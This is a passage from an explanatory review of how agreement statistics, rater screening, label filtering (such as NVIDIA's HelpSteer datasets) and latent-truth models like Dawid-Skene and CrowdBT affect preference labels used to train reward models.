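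High agreement with gold labels can still leave a study's estimate uncertain. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) considers studies in which a language model labels online comments as toxic and researchers use its labels to estimate a pattern, such as how toxicity changes deeper in a thread. The researchers usually check the model against a few hundred gold labels and report how often the model agrees with them. The paper proves that even when the gold labels, kappa and the share of comments flagged are all fixed, the estimate can fall almost anywhere between a lower and an upper bound, including at the bounds. This is because the estimate depends on where the errors occur, and kappa only reflects how many there are.

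Suppose a dataset contains 500 early replies and 500 late ones, and 20% of each are toxic. A model misses 40 toxic replies and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones, so it flags 20% of the replies overall and its kappa is 0.75. If all the misses are early replies and all the false alarms are late ones, toxicity will appear to rise from 12% to 28%. If the misses are all late and the false alarms all early, it will appear to fall from 28% to 12%. If both kinds of error are spread evenly across the two groups, the measured rate will correctly show no change.

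Checking agreement separately for early and late replies would reveal this error. To learn whether toxic comments provoke toxic replies, however, researchers need gold labels for comments paired with their replies, because checking comments individually cannot show whether errors on a comment and its reply are related.

A group of human raters that matches 90% of gold questions may make its remaining errors at random, or it may make them all in favor of the longer answer. A reward model can average out random errors, but it will learn a consistent bias towards length. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which algorithms learned successfully from very noisy labels when the disagreements contained no learnable pattern, but had trouble with highly reproducible labels when the disagreements contained one. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that agreement statistics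 are poor predictors of whether machine learning will succeed.

### What one figure hides about raters and groups

Fleiss' kappa and alpha are calculated from a set of labels without regard to who gave which label. In a later chapter on agreement, Artstein warns that overall statistics may hide differences between raters and between items, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a labeling scheme. Some projects instead apply agreement statistics to individual raters, by averaging a rater's Cohen's kappa with each of the others or by treating a low kappa as a sign of spam.

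Dissenters still score lower than majority raters after agreement is corrected for chance. In the ten-rater example, with balanced labels, the average kappa is about 0.55 for a majority rater and 0.30 for a minority rater. Someone clicking at random would score 0, so kappa separates the minority raters from a spammer, but it also puts them well below equally careful colleagues. Because kappa here is raw agreement on a different scale, it ranks the ten raters exactly as raw agreement does.

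A single figure can also hide two groups that each agree internally but not with each other. Wong and colleagues found an example in a dataset of four million judgments of facial expressions, in which raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labeled the same videos. For "contentment", kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two, so labels from one city did not help predict labels from the other. Raters in the two cities may have read the faces differently or understood the word differently, and agreement within each city could not reveal either difference.

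To measure agreement between groups, Wong and colleagues introduce cross-kappa, κ<sub>x</sub>. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that each comparison pairs a rater from one group with a rater from the other. They then adjust for how much each group agrees internally:

$$\text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\kappa_X}\,\sqrt{\kappa_Y}}$$

The adjustment matters because inconsistent raters will disagree with everybody. For "awe", cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but kappa within each city was just 0.12. The normalized value was 0.69, so raters in the two cities saw awe in roughly the same videos, though individual raters were inconsistent. For "contentment" in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, the normalized value was −0.06.

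In the ten-rater example, kappa is 0.64 within each group and 0.26 between them, which gives a normalized value of 0.40. That is the kappa the two groups would have if nobody made mistakes, since their views agree on 70% of items. If all ten raters shared the same views but made more mistakes, the normalized value would be 1. The calculation can therefore distinguish error from a difference of opinion, which ordinary kappa cannot do, but only if the project's staff already know which raters belong to which group.

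Wong and colleagues propose replication as an alternative to fixed cutoffs. A project would ask a trusted group, such as medical experts or experienced raters, to relabel a random sample of the items. If the trusted group reaches a kappa of only 0.3, then 0.3 is a reasonable expectation for the crowd. A much lower kappa for the crowd might be due to unclear instructions, poorly qualified raters or a more diverse group of raters. This method fits the standard to the task, but as with gold questions, the result depends on whose judgment the project trusts.

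### Averaging several raters

Labels that are unreliable one at a time can become reliable when averaged. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If *r* is 0.25, about the alpha that de Langis and colleagues found, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.50 and the mean of five has a reliability of 0.625. Twelve raters are needed to reach 0.80. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, raters graded answers from 0 to 4. Alpha was 0.57 for a single grade, and the mean grade of a panel had a reliability of 0.80, which is about what the formula predicts for three raters.

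This weakens the case for removing raters to raise agreement, because a project could pay for more labels per pair instead. The formula assumes, however, that raters' errors are independent. If the raters all favor long answers, averaging their labels will preserve that bias.

When raters choose between *A* and *B*, the average is the share who choose each answer. This share is called a soft label when developers use it as a training target. Adding raters gives a steadier estimate of how one population divides, but it does not make that population representative. By the formula, the average of five raters would have a reliability of 0.80 for "contentment" in Mexico City and 0.90 in Kuala Lumpur. Both averages would meet Krippendorff's standard but would still be unrelated to each other.

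### Agreement as a target

Project managers can reach a required kappa without improving anyone's judgment. Removing the two minority raters from the ten-rater example raises Fleiss' kappa from 0.50 to 0.64, which changes Landis and Koch's label from "moderate" to "substantial". HelpSteer2 raised its kappa by filtering labels. Merging categories can also raise agreement. In the study of unstated arguments, reducing three categories to two raised it in every batch.

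Letting raters confer can also raise agreement. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's rule that raters must work independently, from instructions fixed in advance, for their labels to measure reproducibility. Raters who discuss items or settle them by vote may produce better labels, but their agreement no longer shows what a new group would do with the same instructions. Long-standing colleagues pose a similar problem because they may agree through a shared, unwritten understanding of the project's aims.

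For these reasons, very high agreement can be a sign of a problem. Wong and colleagues advise that if crowd raters agree with each other much more than a trusted group does on the same items, the raters may be colluding, or the instructions may be so simple that they no longer describe the original task.

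## How laboratories and vendors screen raters and filter labels

Published agreement figures describe the labels that remain after a project has chosen its raters and discarded some of their work. Few laboratories explain how they make those choices, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2022. OpenAI tested candidates on how often they agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic chose raters by how well they wrote.

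### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive material in a set of prompts and answers, and ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality. OpenAI compared both sets of judgments with its researchers' own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and a grade of 6 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively.

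These cutoffs work like gold questions. If the researchers shared the majority's view in the ten-rater example, a strict 75% cutoff would reject both minority raters. OpenAI had reason to avoid that outcome because it wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. It could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which groups they knew well.

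A cutoff of 75% is also demanding for judgments of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a researcher from that project could easily have missed the cutoff when scored against a colleague.

The screened raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group, whom OpenAI hired through the same vendors without any test, agreed on 77.3%. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups may have judged different material, so the comparison cannot show that screening lowered agreement. The screened group's rate does show that raters can pass a test of agreement with researchers and still disagree with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons.

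OpenAI also divided its screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The small difference suggests that the raters were fairly interchangeable, as one might expect of people selected for agreeing with the same researchers. OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with unscreened raters, so how much screening contributed is unknown.

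In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with a model would also judge its answers well. Writing was easier to check than labels. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering.

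The researchers invited US workers on Mechanical Turk who held Amazon's Master qualification. About 20 of the most prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, looking for sophistication and variety, and drew up a list of people to keep working with. They banned a few others for very low-quality data. They later hired more raters through the freelance platform Upwork, with similarly light vetting.

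Anthropic still excluded workers outside the US because spot checks suggested that the general and international pools on Mechanical Turk produced much worse data, although it made no systematic comparison. Its raters' earlier records may also have depended on agreement, since Mechanical Turk let customers reject work automatically when a worker's agreement score was low. To filter labels, Anthropic discarded every comparison for which the rater had chosen the weakest available strength of preference, regardless of what other raters chose.

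Bai and colleagues measured agreement between raters and researchers only after collecting the labels, and called the rate of 63% poor. But on a sample of about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the raters did. Random errors by individual raters could explain this, because training on many labels averages such errors out.

The raters also shared a mistake, often preferring answers with broken web links. An agreement score is a poor way to catch this because a rater who tested the links and marked the answer down would disagree with the others.

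### What laboratories disclose now

Developers now publish little about how they screen raters and filter labels. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how developers select and prepare raters and whether they filter preference data. Most of the answers came from the first papers in each family. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their early projects well, but then disclosed less or stopped disclosing altogether.

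For GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5, Chalkidis found nothing further about how raters were selected. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside data platforms engage and manage the workers. The Gemini report refers to Google's best practices for data work and says that some projects consider raters' gender, age and ethnicity, but not whether preference labeling is one of those projects. The Gemma and Qwen documents do not describe how raters were selected, and none of the three families' documents say whether the developers filtered their preference data.

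Meta's report on Llama 2 describes a multi-stage test in which candidates had to show that they understood the guidelines and that their judgments matched Meta's quality criteria and its rules on sensitive topics. Chalkidis notes that this test may have applied only to people who wrote example answers for training, not to those who compared answers. For Llama 3, Meta removed preference pairs whose two answers were too similar, a filter that requires no second rater.

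Chalkidis does not rule out commercial secrecy as a reason for the decline, but gives more weight to other changes. Companies now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and increasingly train on judgments and text generated by models. He also cites journalists who have reported since 2023 that companies outsource this kind of work around the world, mainly to the Global South, which the companies do not acknowledge in their own documents.

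His audit ends in September 2025, but Anthropic's system card of September 2026 still lists preference selection among the jobs of workers the company engages through data platforms. Because intermediaries manage this work, it is hard for an outsider to tell how much agreement scoring goes on. The bans and accuracy cutoffs in Toloka's and Appen's documentation take effect before a customer receives any labels, so a laboratory that never calculates an agreement score may still be buying labels from people whom a vendor has selected by agreement.

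### HelpSteer2, step by step

NVIDIA has described both its vendor's filtering and its own, for a series of public datasets called HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, worked with about 1,000 English-speaking raters in the United States, whom they engaged through the vendor Scale AI. The process had five main steps:

1. Three raters score each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They score the two answers to a prompt one after the other.
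2. If the three helpfulness scores differ by more than 2 points, two more raters score the answer.
3. NVIDIA keeps the scores of the three raters who agree most.
4. Scale AI puts every annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. It removes the work of raters whom it considers untrusted or who consistently show low agreement with others.
5. NVIDIA drops a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either of its answers still differ by more than 2 points. This removes about 10% of the samples.

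By the end, NVIDIA and Scale AI had excluded about half of all annotations. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

The third step can reverse a judgment. Suppose the first three raters score an answer 4, 4 and 1 for helpfulness. Because the scores are 3 points apart, two more raters join, and both give it 1. NVIDIA then keeps the three 1s and discards both 4s. The dataset now shows three raters unanimously scoring the answer as poor, although the five raters split three to two.

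The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much each step removed. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five answers needed the two extra raters. If that average covers all the annotations, keeping three raters per answer and dropping a tenth of the samples would exclude only about a fifth of them. The reviews and the removal of raters must then account for most of the missing half. Wang and colleagues do not say how many raters Scale AI removed, or how many of those were careless rather than holding a minority view.

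Agreement rose considerably during the process. The table gives the quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, for each of the five qualities. The last column shows how closely each quality's scores tracked the helpfulness scores in the finished dataset.

| Quality | First labels | After clearer guidelines, reviews and removals | After dropping high-disagreement samples | Correlation with helpfulness |
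|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

Selection probably does not explain all of the first increase. During the project, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. Clearer guidelines can improve labels without the removal of any raters. Agreement also rose on all five qualities, by between 0.12 and 0.24, as it would if Scale AI had removed careless work, because a rater who is not reading will disagree with others about length as well as helpfulness.

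The second increase has a different pattern. After NVIDIA dropped samples because raters disagreed about helpfulness, kappa rose by about 0.08 for both helpfulness and correctness, which received almost identical scores. It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. If careless clicking had caused most of the disagreement on the dropped samples, agreement about verbosity should have risen more. It seems more likely that attentive raters disagreed about whether an answer was right or useful, although some of them may have missed an error.

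Wang and colleagues filtered labels because their early experiments indicated that agreement between raters was crucial for training, as noisy labels can obscure what earns a high score. They acknowledge that raters can also differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", not only because they misunderstood the task. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

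### When every remaining rater picks the same winner

The same project also collected direct comparisons, which NVIDIA released later. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters score each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so raters could not call a tie, because NVIDIA wanted them to look closely at small differences. They could mark both answers as invalid.

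NVIDIA again kept the three most similar labels for each pair. It dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points, which removed 10% of pairs. For example, a pair with the labels −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because its three most similar labels, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points. NVIDIA then averaged the three labels and rounded to a whole number. It excluded a further 22% of pairs from training because their average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

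Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the first two rules, and to 0.878 after the third. Together the rules ensure that whenever three labels remain, they all favor the same answer and can differ only on how much better it is. Two labels on opposite sides of the scale can be within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Three labels that mix −1 and 1 average to plus or minus one third, which rounds to zero, so NVIDIA excludes the pair.

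NVIDIA wanted to avoid training on pairs for which it could not confidently estimate a correct preference. A pair on which raters split evenly gives a reward model little information about which answer is better, but it could still teach the model that the two are about equally good. A dataset without such pairs contains few examples of comparably good answers.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied similar rules on a larger scale. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions labeled over 40,000 pairs. Scale AI supplied the raters for general prompts, science and code, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science prompts, software engineering work experience for the code, and fluency for the other languages. Overall kappa was 0.890, which NVIDIA attributes to strict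 recruitment, the removal of underperforming raters, and the filtering of outlying labels and high-disagreement pairs.

NVIDIA dropped pairs from this dataset when raters disagreed widely, reasoning that the task was probably "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. If raters had missed something, a review could correct the labels, but the rule deletes the pair in either case.

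Vendors can also influence how raters use the scale. Scale AI's raters most often called one answer "better", while Translated's raters, who labeled the multilingual pairs, clustered around the middle of the scale. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more evenly matched answers. Clustered labels can lower kappa, because it compares the size of disagreements with the overall spread of the labels. Kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and 0.896 for the general ones. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, the disagreements were about the same size in both sets, so the multilingual kappa was lower mainly because those raters used milder labels.

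### Perfect agreement from coin flips

Suppose five raters label each pair of answers *A* or *B* by flipping a coin, without reading the answers. At least three of the five labels must match. If the project keeps only the three most similar labels for each pair, the remaining labels will agree perfectly, and kappa will rise from 0 to 1.

NVIDIA's longer scale does not prevent this. Its labels run from −3 to 3 with no zero, so at least three of any five must favor the same answer, and those three can differ by at most 2 points. A pair with five labels therefore always passes the spread rule, however much the raters disagreed. If all five raters chose among the six options at random, the labels kept under NVIDIA's rules would have a quadratic-weighted kappa above 0.8.

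NVIDIA's raters were clearly not choosing at random. Their kappa before filtering was 0.489, and random choice would give 0. About 90% of NVIDIA's pairs also passed the spread rule. Most answers in HelpSteer2 had only three raters, which makes the rule much stricter than it is with five, and three random labels would pass only 28% of the time. Together, these results are good evidence that most of the raters were doing the task. The kappa after filtering can't show this, because random raters could also produce one above 0.8.

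Wang and colleagues conclude in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that removing outlying labels is an effective way to improve agreement, and that the final kappa of 0.878 suggests good reliability. Removing outlying labels improves agreement in any set of labels, and the claim about reliability is doubtful if reliability means that new raters would give similar labels. New raters would probably agree on the surviving pairs more than the raw kappa of 0.489 suggests, because NVIDIA removed many of the pairs that divided people. But they would probably not reach 0.878, because their own outlying labels would still be included. NVIDIA could test this by having a new group label a sample of the surviving pairs and reporting kappa for all of their labels.

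### Whether filtering produced better reward models

A developer may not care how the agreement arose if the labels train a better reward model. NVIDIA's results are strong evidence that they do. The company tested its models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A model gets credit when it scores the chosen answer higher.

The table shows how the base model Llama 3 70B performed after NVIDIA trained it separately on each of four datasets. The "hard chat" part of the benchmark tests whether models can tell a good answer from a better one.

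| Training data | RewardBench overall | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 73.9 | 54.6 |
| Original HelpSteer | 66.1 | 59.7 |

HelpSteer2 achieved this with only about 10,000 pairs, less than a tenth as many as Anthropic's dataset. On the hard chat items, the model trained on Anthropic's data did little better than chance. This suggests that a small, heavily filtered set is worth more than varied, lightly checked labels, at least for fine distinctions between good answers.

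The comparison between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 does not show how much of the gain came from filtering, because the datasets also differ in other ways. HelpSteer2's answers came from stronger models and were three times as long. Its prompts came mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT, while HelpSteer's were business tasks. At least three raters scored each HelpSteer2 answer, instead of one, which reduces random error even without filtering.

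*HelpSteer2-Preference* contains a more direct test. NVIDIA trained its reward model on the filtered pairs and then undid the filtering in two stages:

| Training labels | RewardBench overall | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| Three most similar labels, high-disagreement pairs removed | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Three most similar labels, high-disagreement pairs included | 92.7 | 84.2 |
| All labels, high-disagreement pairs included | 92.3 | 82.2 |

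Each stage lowered the score, even though the model had more training data. Wang and colleagues say this supports their belief that a smaller, cleaner dataset works better than a larger, noisier one. This result is the best evidence in the HelpSteer papers that filtering by agreement helps, and the steady decline on hard chat items makes it more persuasive.

The differences are small, though, and NVIDIA reports a single score for each version, without margins of error. For each one, it chose the best of several saved models by their results on RewardBench itself, which adds some luck to every score. When NVIDIA removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, less than half a percent of the dataset, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, and it described the two results as not very different. Restoring all the outlying labels lowered the score by the same 0.4 points.

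The experiment also did not test removing people for low agreement, the step that matters most for individual raters. NVIDIA put back outlying labels and contested pairs, but not the labels of people whom Scale AI had removed. Testing this step would mean training one model with those raters' labels and another without them, on the same number of labels. It would also require separating careless raters from those who consistently held a different view.

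RewardBench favors filtering to some extent, because it has one chosen answer for every prompt. A model that correctly predicts a six-to-four split among raters scores no higher than one that is certain of the winner. Benchmark developers often remove contested items too. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for judging text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science labeled it, and the project discarded 15% of items because the students' preferences conflicted. If developers remove disagreement from both the training data and the test, a good score cannot show what the model lost by training without it.

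By 2025 NVIDIA had stopped using RewardBench to compare top models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* explains that the best models scored above 95% and that the benchmark contained misleading clues, such as formatting differences between right and wrong answers to math problems. NVIDIA switched to two harder tests, and its best reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous best published results.

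NVIDIA also trained models on each part of HelpSteer3-Preference separately, which allows a rough check on whether higher kappa goes with better results.

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5 | 72.0 |

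On RM-Bench, the ranking of the models is exactly the reverse of the ranking of their datasets by kappa. On JudgeBench, the code model did best and the other three were close together. These results show that something other than kappa determined how useful the labels were. Because the differences in kappa are small and the four datasets also differ in subject, size and vendor, the results cannot show that lower agreement is an advantage.

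NVIDIA attributes much of the multilingual model's lead on RM-Bench to how it handles answer length. When both answers were concise, the multilingual model chose correctly 84.7% of the time, and a model trained on all the English-language pairs did so 84.6% of the time. When the correct answer was concise and the wrong one was longer, the multilingual model chose correctly 78.3% of the time and the English-language model 59.8%. A filter that keeps the most similar labels will not remove a preference for longer answers if the raters share it.

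## Models that infer one true label and each rater's reliability

NVIDIA's filters discard outlying labels and count the remaining ones equally. A latent-truth model instead keeps every label and gives more weight to raters who appear more reliable. It assumes that each item has one unobserved true label and estimates that label together with each rater's tendency to make errors.

The approach comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knows the patients' true responses. They used expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters' error rates, and called it "slow but sure". Data-labeling companies still offer the method, as Toloka does in Crowd-Kit, its software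 library for combining raters' labels.

### Alternating between labels and raters

Dawid and Skene's model has an error table for each rater. The entry *e<sub>i</sub>*(*l* | *t*) is the probability that rater *i* gives label *l* to an item whose true label is *t*. For a choice between *A* and *B*, the table gives the probability of each answer when the true label is *A* and when it is *B*.

The calculation can start from the share of raters who chose each label. Let *q<sub>k</sub>*(*t*) be the current probability that *t* is the true label of item *k*. The algorithm treats these probabilities as correct and works out each rater's error table from them, along with π(*t*), the overall share of items whose true label is *t*:

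$$e_i(l \mid t) = \frac{\sum_k q_k(t)\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ik}=l]}{\sum_k q_k(t)}, \qquad \pi(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} q_k(t)$$

The sums in the first formula cover the items that rater *i* labeled. The algorithm then treats the error tables as correct and recalculates the probability of each true label:

$$q_k(t) = \frac{\pi(t)\prod_i e_i(y_{ik} \mid t)}{\sum_{t'} \pi(t')\prod_i e_i(y_{ik} \mid t')}$$

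Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses *A*, while two raters who are right 60% of the time choose *B*. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if *A* is the true label and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if *B* is. If *A* and *B* are equally common as true labels, the probability of *A* is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, although *B* won the vote. In the next round, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this pair, and each of the others gets 0.2.

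The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so the result can depend on the starting point.

If *A* and *B* are equally common and each rater errs equally often in both directions, the second step becomes a weighted vote:

$$\ln\frac{q_k(A)}{q_k(B)} = \sum_{i \text{ chose } A} w_i - \sum_{i \text{ chose } B} w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

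Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is rater *i*'s estimated accuracy, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its log-odds. A rater with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and a rater with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so one rater at 90% can outvote five at 60%. A rater with 50% accuracy has a weight of zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, and the rater's choice of *A* counts as evidence for *B*.

### Bias and random error

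Some mismatches that lower a rater's agreement score are predictable enough to correct. In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) argue that techniques misjudge workers when they mix recoverable biases with unrecoverable error, and propose a quality score that separates the two.

Two raters might each pick the better answer 74% of the time, on pairs where the better answer is equally likely to come first or second. One makes random mistakes, so the answer they choose is better 74% of the time, whichever position it is in. The other favours the first answer, choosing it on 98% of the pairs where it is better and 50% of the pairs where it is worse. When this biased rater chooses the second answer, it is better 96% of the time, but when they choose the first, it is better only 66% of the time. An error table captures this difference. A project with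 a 75% cutoff would dismiss both raters and lose the biased rater's choices of the second answer, which are very informative.

A rater who always picks the worse answer, perhaps after misreading the scale, agrees with the truth 0% of the time, but reversing their labels gives the right answer every time. In Dawid and Skene's model, this rater is as useful as a perfect one.

The error table can only correct biases tied to the labels. If the interface shuffles the answers and labels the first one *A*, the table can reveal a preference for the first position but not for longer answers, because the longer answer is sometimes *A* and sometimes *B*. To correct for length, a model would need each answer's length as an input. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe an earlier model, FactorBT, that takes known but irrelevant features of a comparison as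 inputs and estimates how strongly each rater responds to them. Its users still have to decide which features are irrelevant, and some raters may prefer longer answers because they find them more useful.

### Difficult items and careless raters

Dawid and Skene's model gives a rater the same error table for every item, however difficult. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in 2009 with a model called GLAD, for labels with two options:

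$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ is correct on item } k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i \beta_k}}$$

The rater's ability, α<sub>*i*</sub>, is positive for a skilled rater, zero for someone who cannot tell the options apart, and negative for someone who tends to pick the wrong one. The item's easiness, β<sub>*k*</sub>, is always positive and approaches zero on items so hard that everyone is guessing. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 90% of the time when easiness is 1.1, but only 60% when it is 0.2. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers a rater's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one.

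In one simulation by Whitehill and colleagues, half of 1,000 images were easy. On the hard half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but at that ratio majority vote would almost never be wrong. The 11.2% error rate fits the reverse ratio, with a few good raters among many bad ones, which is when weighting raters helps most.

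The researchers also asked 20 workers on Mechanical Turk to identify genuine smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 125 of 160 photographs, while majority vote matched them on 115.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents another model, MACE, which focuses on spammers. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true label or ignores the item and follows a spamming strategy, such as always choosing *A* or choosing *A* and *B* equally often. Each rater has a competence θ<sub>*i*</sub>, the probability of answering properly, and a set of probabilities for the labels they give when spamming. The assumption that anyone who tries gets the right answer is a deliberate simplification.

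Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three existing datasets for which they had expert answers. Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether one sentence follows from another, how two events relate in time, and which sense of a word a sentence uses. The table shows how strongly each measure of rater quality correlated with the share of items the rater got right.

| Measure of rater quality | Sentence inference | Event timing | Word sense |
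|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with other raters | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE competence | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

This is good evidence that a latent-truth model identifies careful raters better than agreement does when items have correct answers. The labels themselves improved less. Compared with majority vote, MACE raised accuracy from 90% to 93% on sentence inference and from 93% to 94% on event timing, and both methods reached 99% on word sense.

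The figures in the table come from a version of MACE with a prior assumption that most raters either try hard or barely try. Without that assumption, the correlation on word sense was only 0.44, so the ranking of raters can depend on what the model's designers assume about them.

MACE can also leave out items whose inferred labels are uncertain. Dropping the least certain 10% raised accuracy to 95% on sentence inference and 97% on event timing. In preference data, doing the same would probably remove many contested pairs.

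Hovy and colleagues present weighting raters as an alternative to dismissing those with low agreement, a practice with no clear point at which to stop. But Fleisig and colleagues note that some projects have excluded people whose MACE competence scores fell below a cutoff.

### Adding reliability to Bradley-Terry

All three models treat each preference pair as a separate item and ignore how much better one answer is than the other. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead built rater reliability into the Bradley-Terry model. Their version, CrowdBT, gives the probability that rater *i* prefers *A* as

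$$P_i(A \succ B) = \eta_i\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + (1-\eta_i)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

Here η<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the rater reports the true preference. If *A*'s reward is higher by 2, a rater with η = 1 chooses *A* 88% of the time, as in the ordinary model, and a rater with η = 0.9 does so about 80% of the time. A spammer with η = 0.5 chooses *A* half the time whatever the rewards are, so their labels have no effect on the fitted rewards. A rater with η = 0 chooses *A* 12% of the time, and the model treats their labels as reversed.

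Chen and colleagues compared CrowdBT with Bradley-Terry in simulations with 100 objects and 100 raters. When raters reported the true preference two-thirds of the time on average, CrowdBT ordered 87% of object pairs correctly, against 80% for Bradley-Terry. When raters did so only one-third of the time, CrowdBT ordered 11% correctly, so its ranking was almost reversed. It had started by assuming that every rater was perfect. Starting instead from each rater's accuracy on five gold questions raised the figure to 90%.

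In another experiment, 624 people compared documents by reading difficulty. CrowdBT ordered 69.8% of pairings correctly and Bradley-Terry 68.2%. The worst result, 66.9%, came from taking the majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley-Terry, as many developers of reward models do.

Shejole and colleagues use a different formula, in which the rater's competence multiplies the difference in reward:

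$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

Competence β runs from −1 for a rater who inverts the ranking, through 0 for one who answers at random, to 1 for one who follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A CrowdBT rater with η = 0.8 and a rater with β = 0.6 in this formula perform almost identically on close pairs, and both choose the better answer about 64% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. When the rewards differ by 4, the first chooses correctly 79% of the time and the second 92%. CrowdBT suits raters who sometimes stop paying attention and miss even obvious differences, while the newer formula suits raters who struggle mainly with close calls. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two similar models for preference raters, one in which they switch between committed and random answering and another in which a commitment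 level scales the difference in reward.

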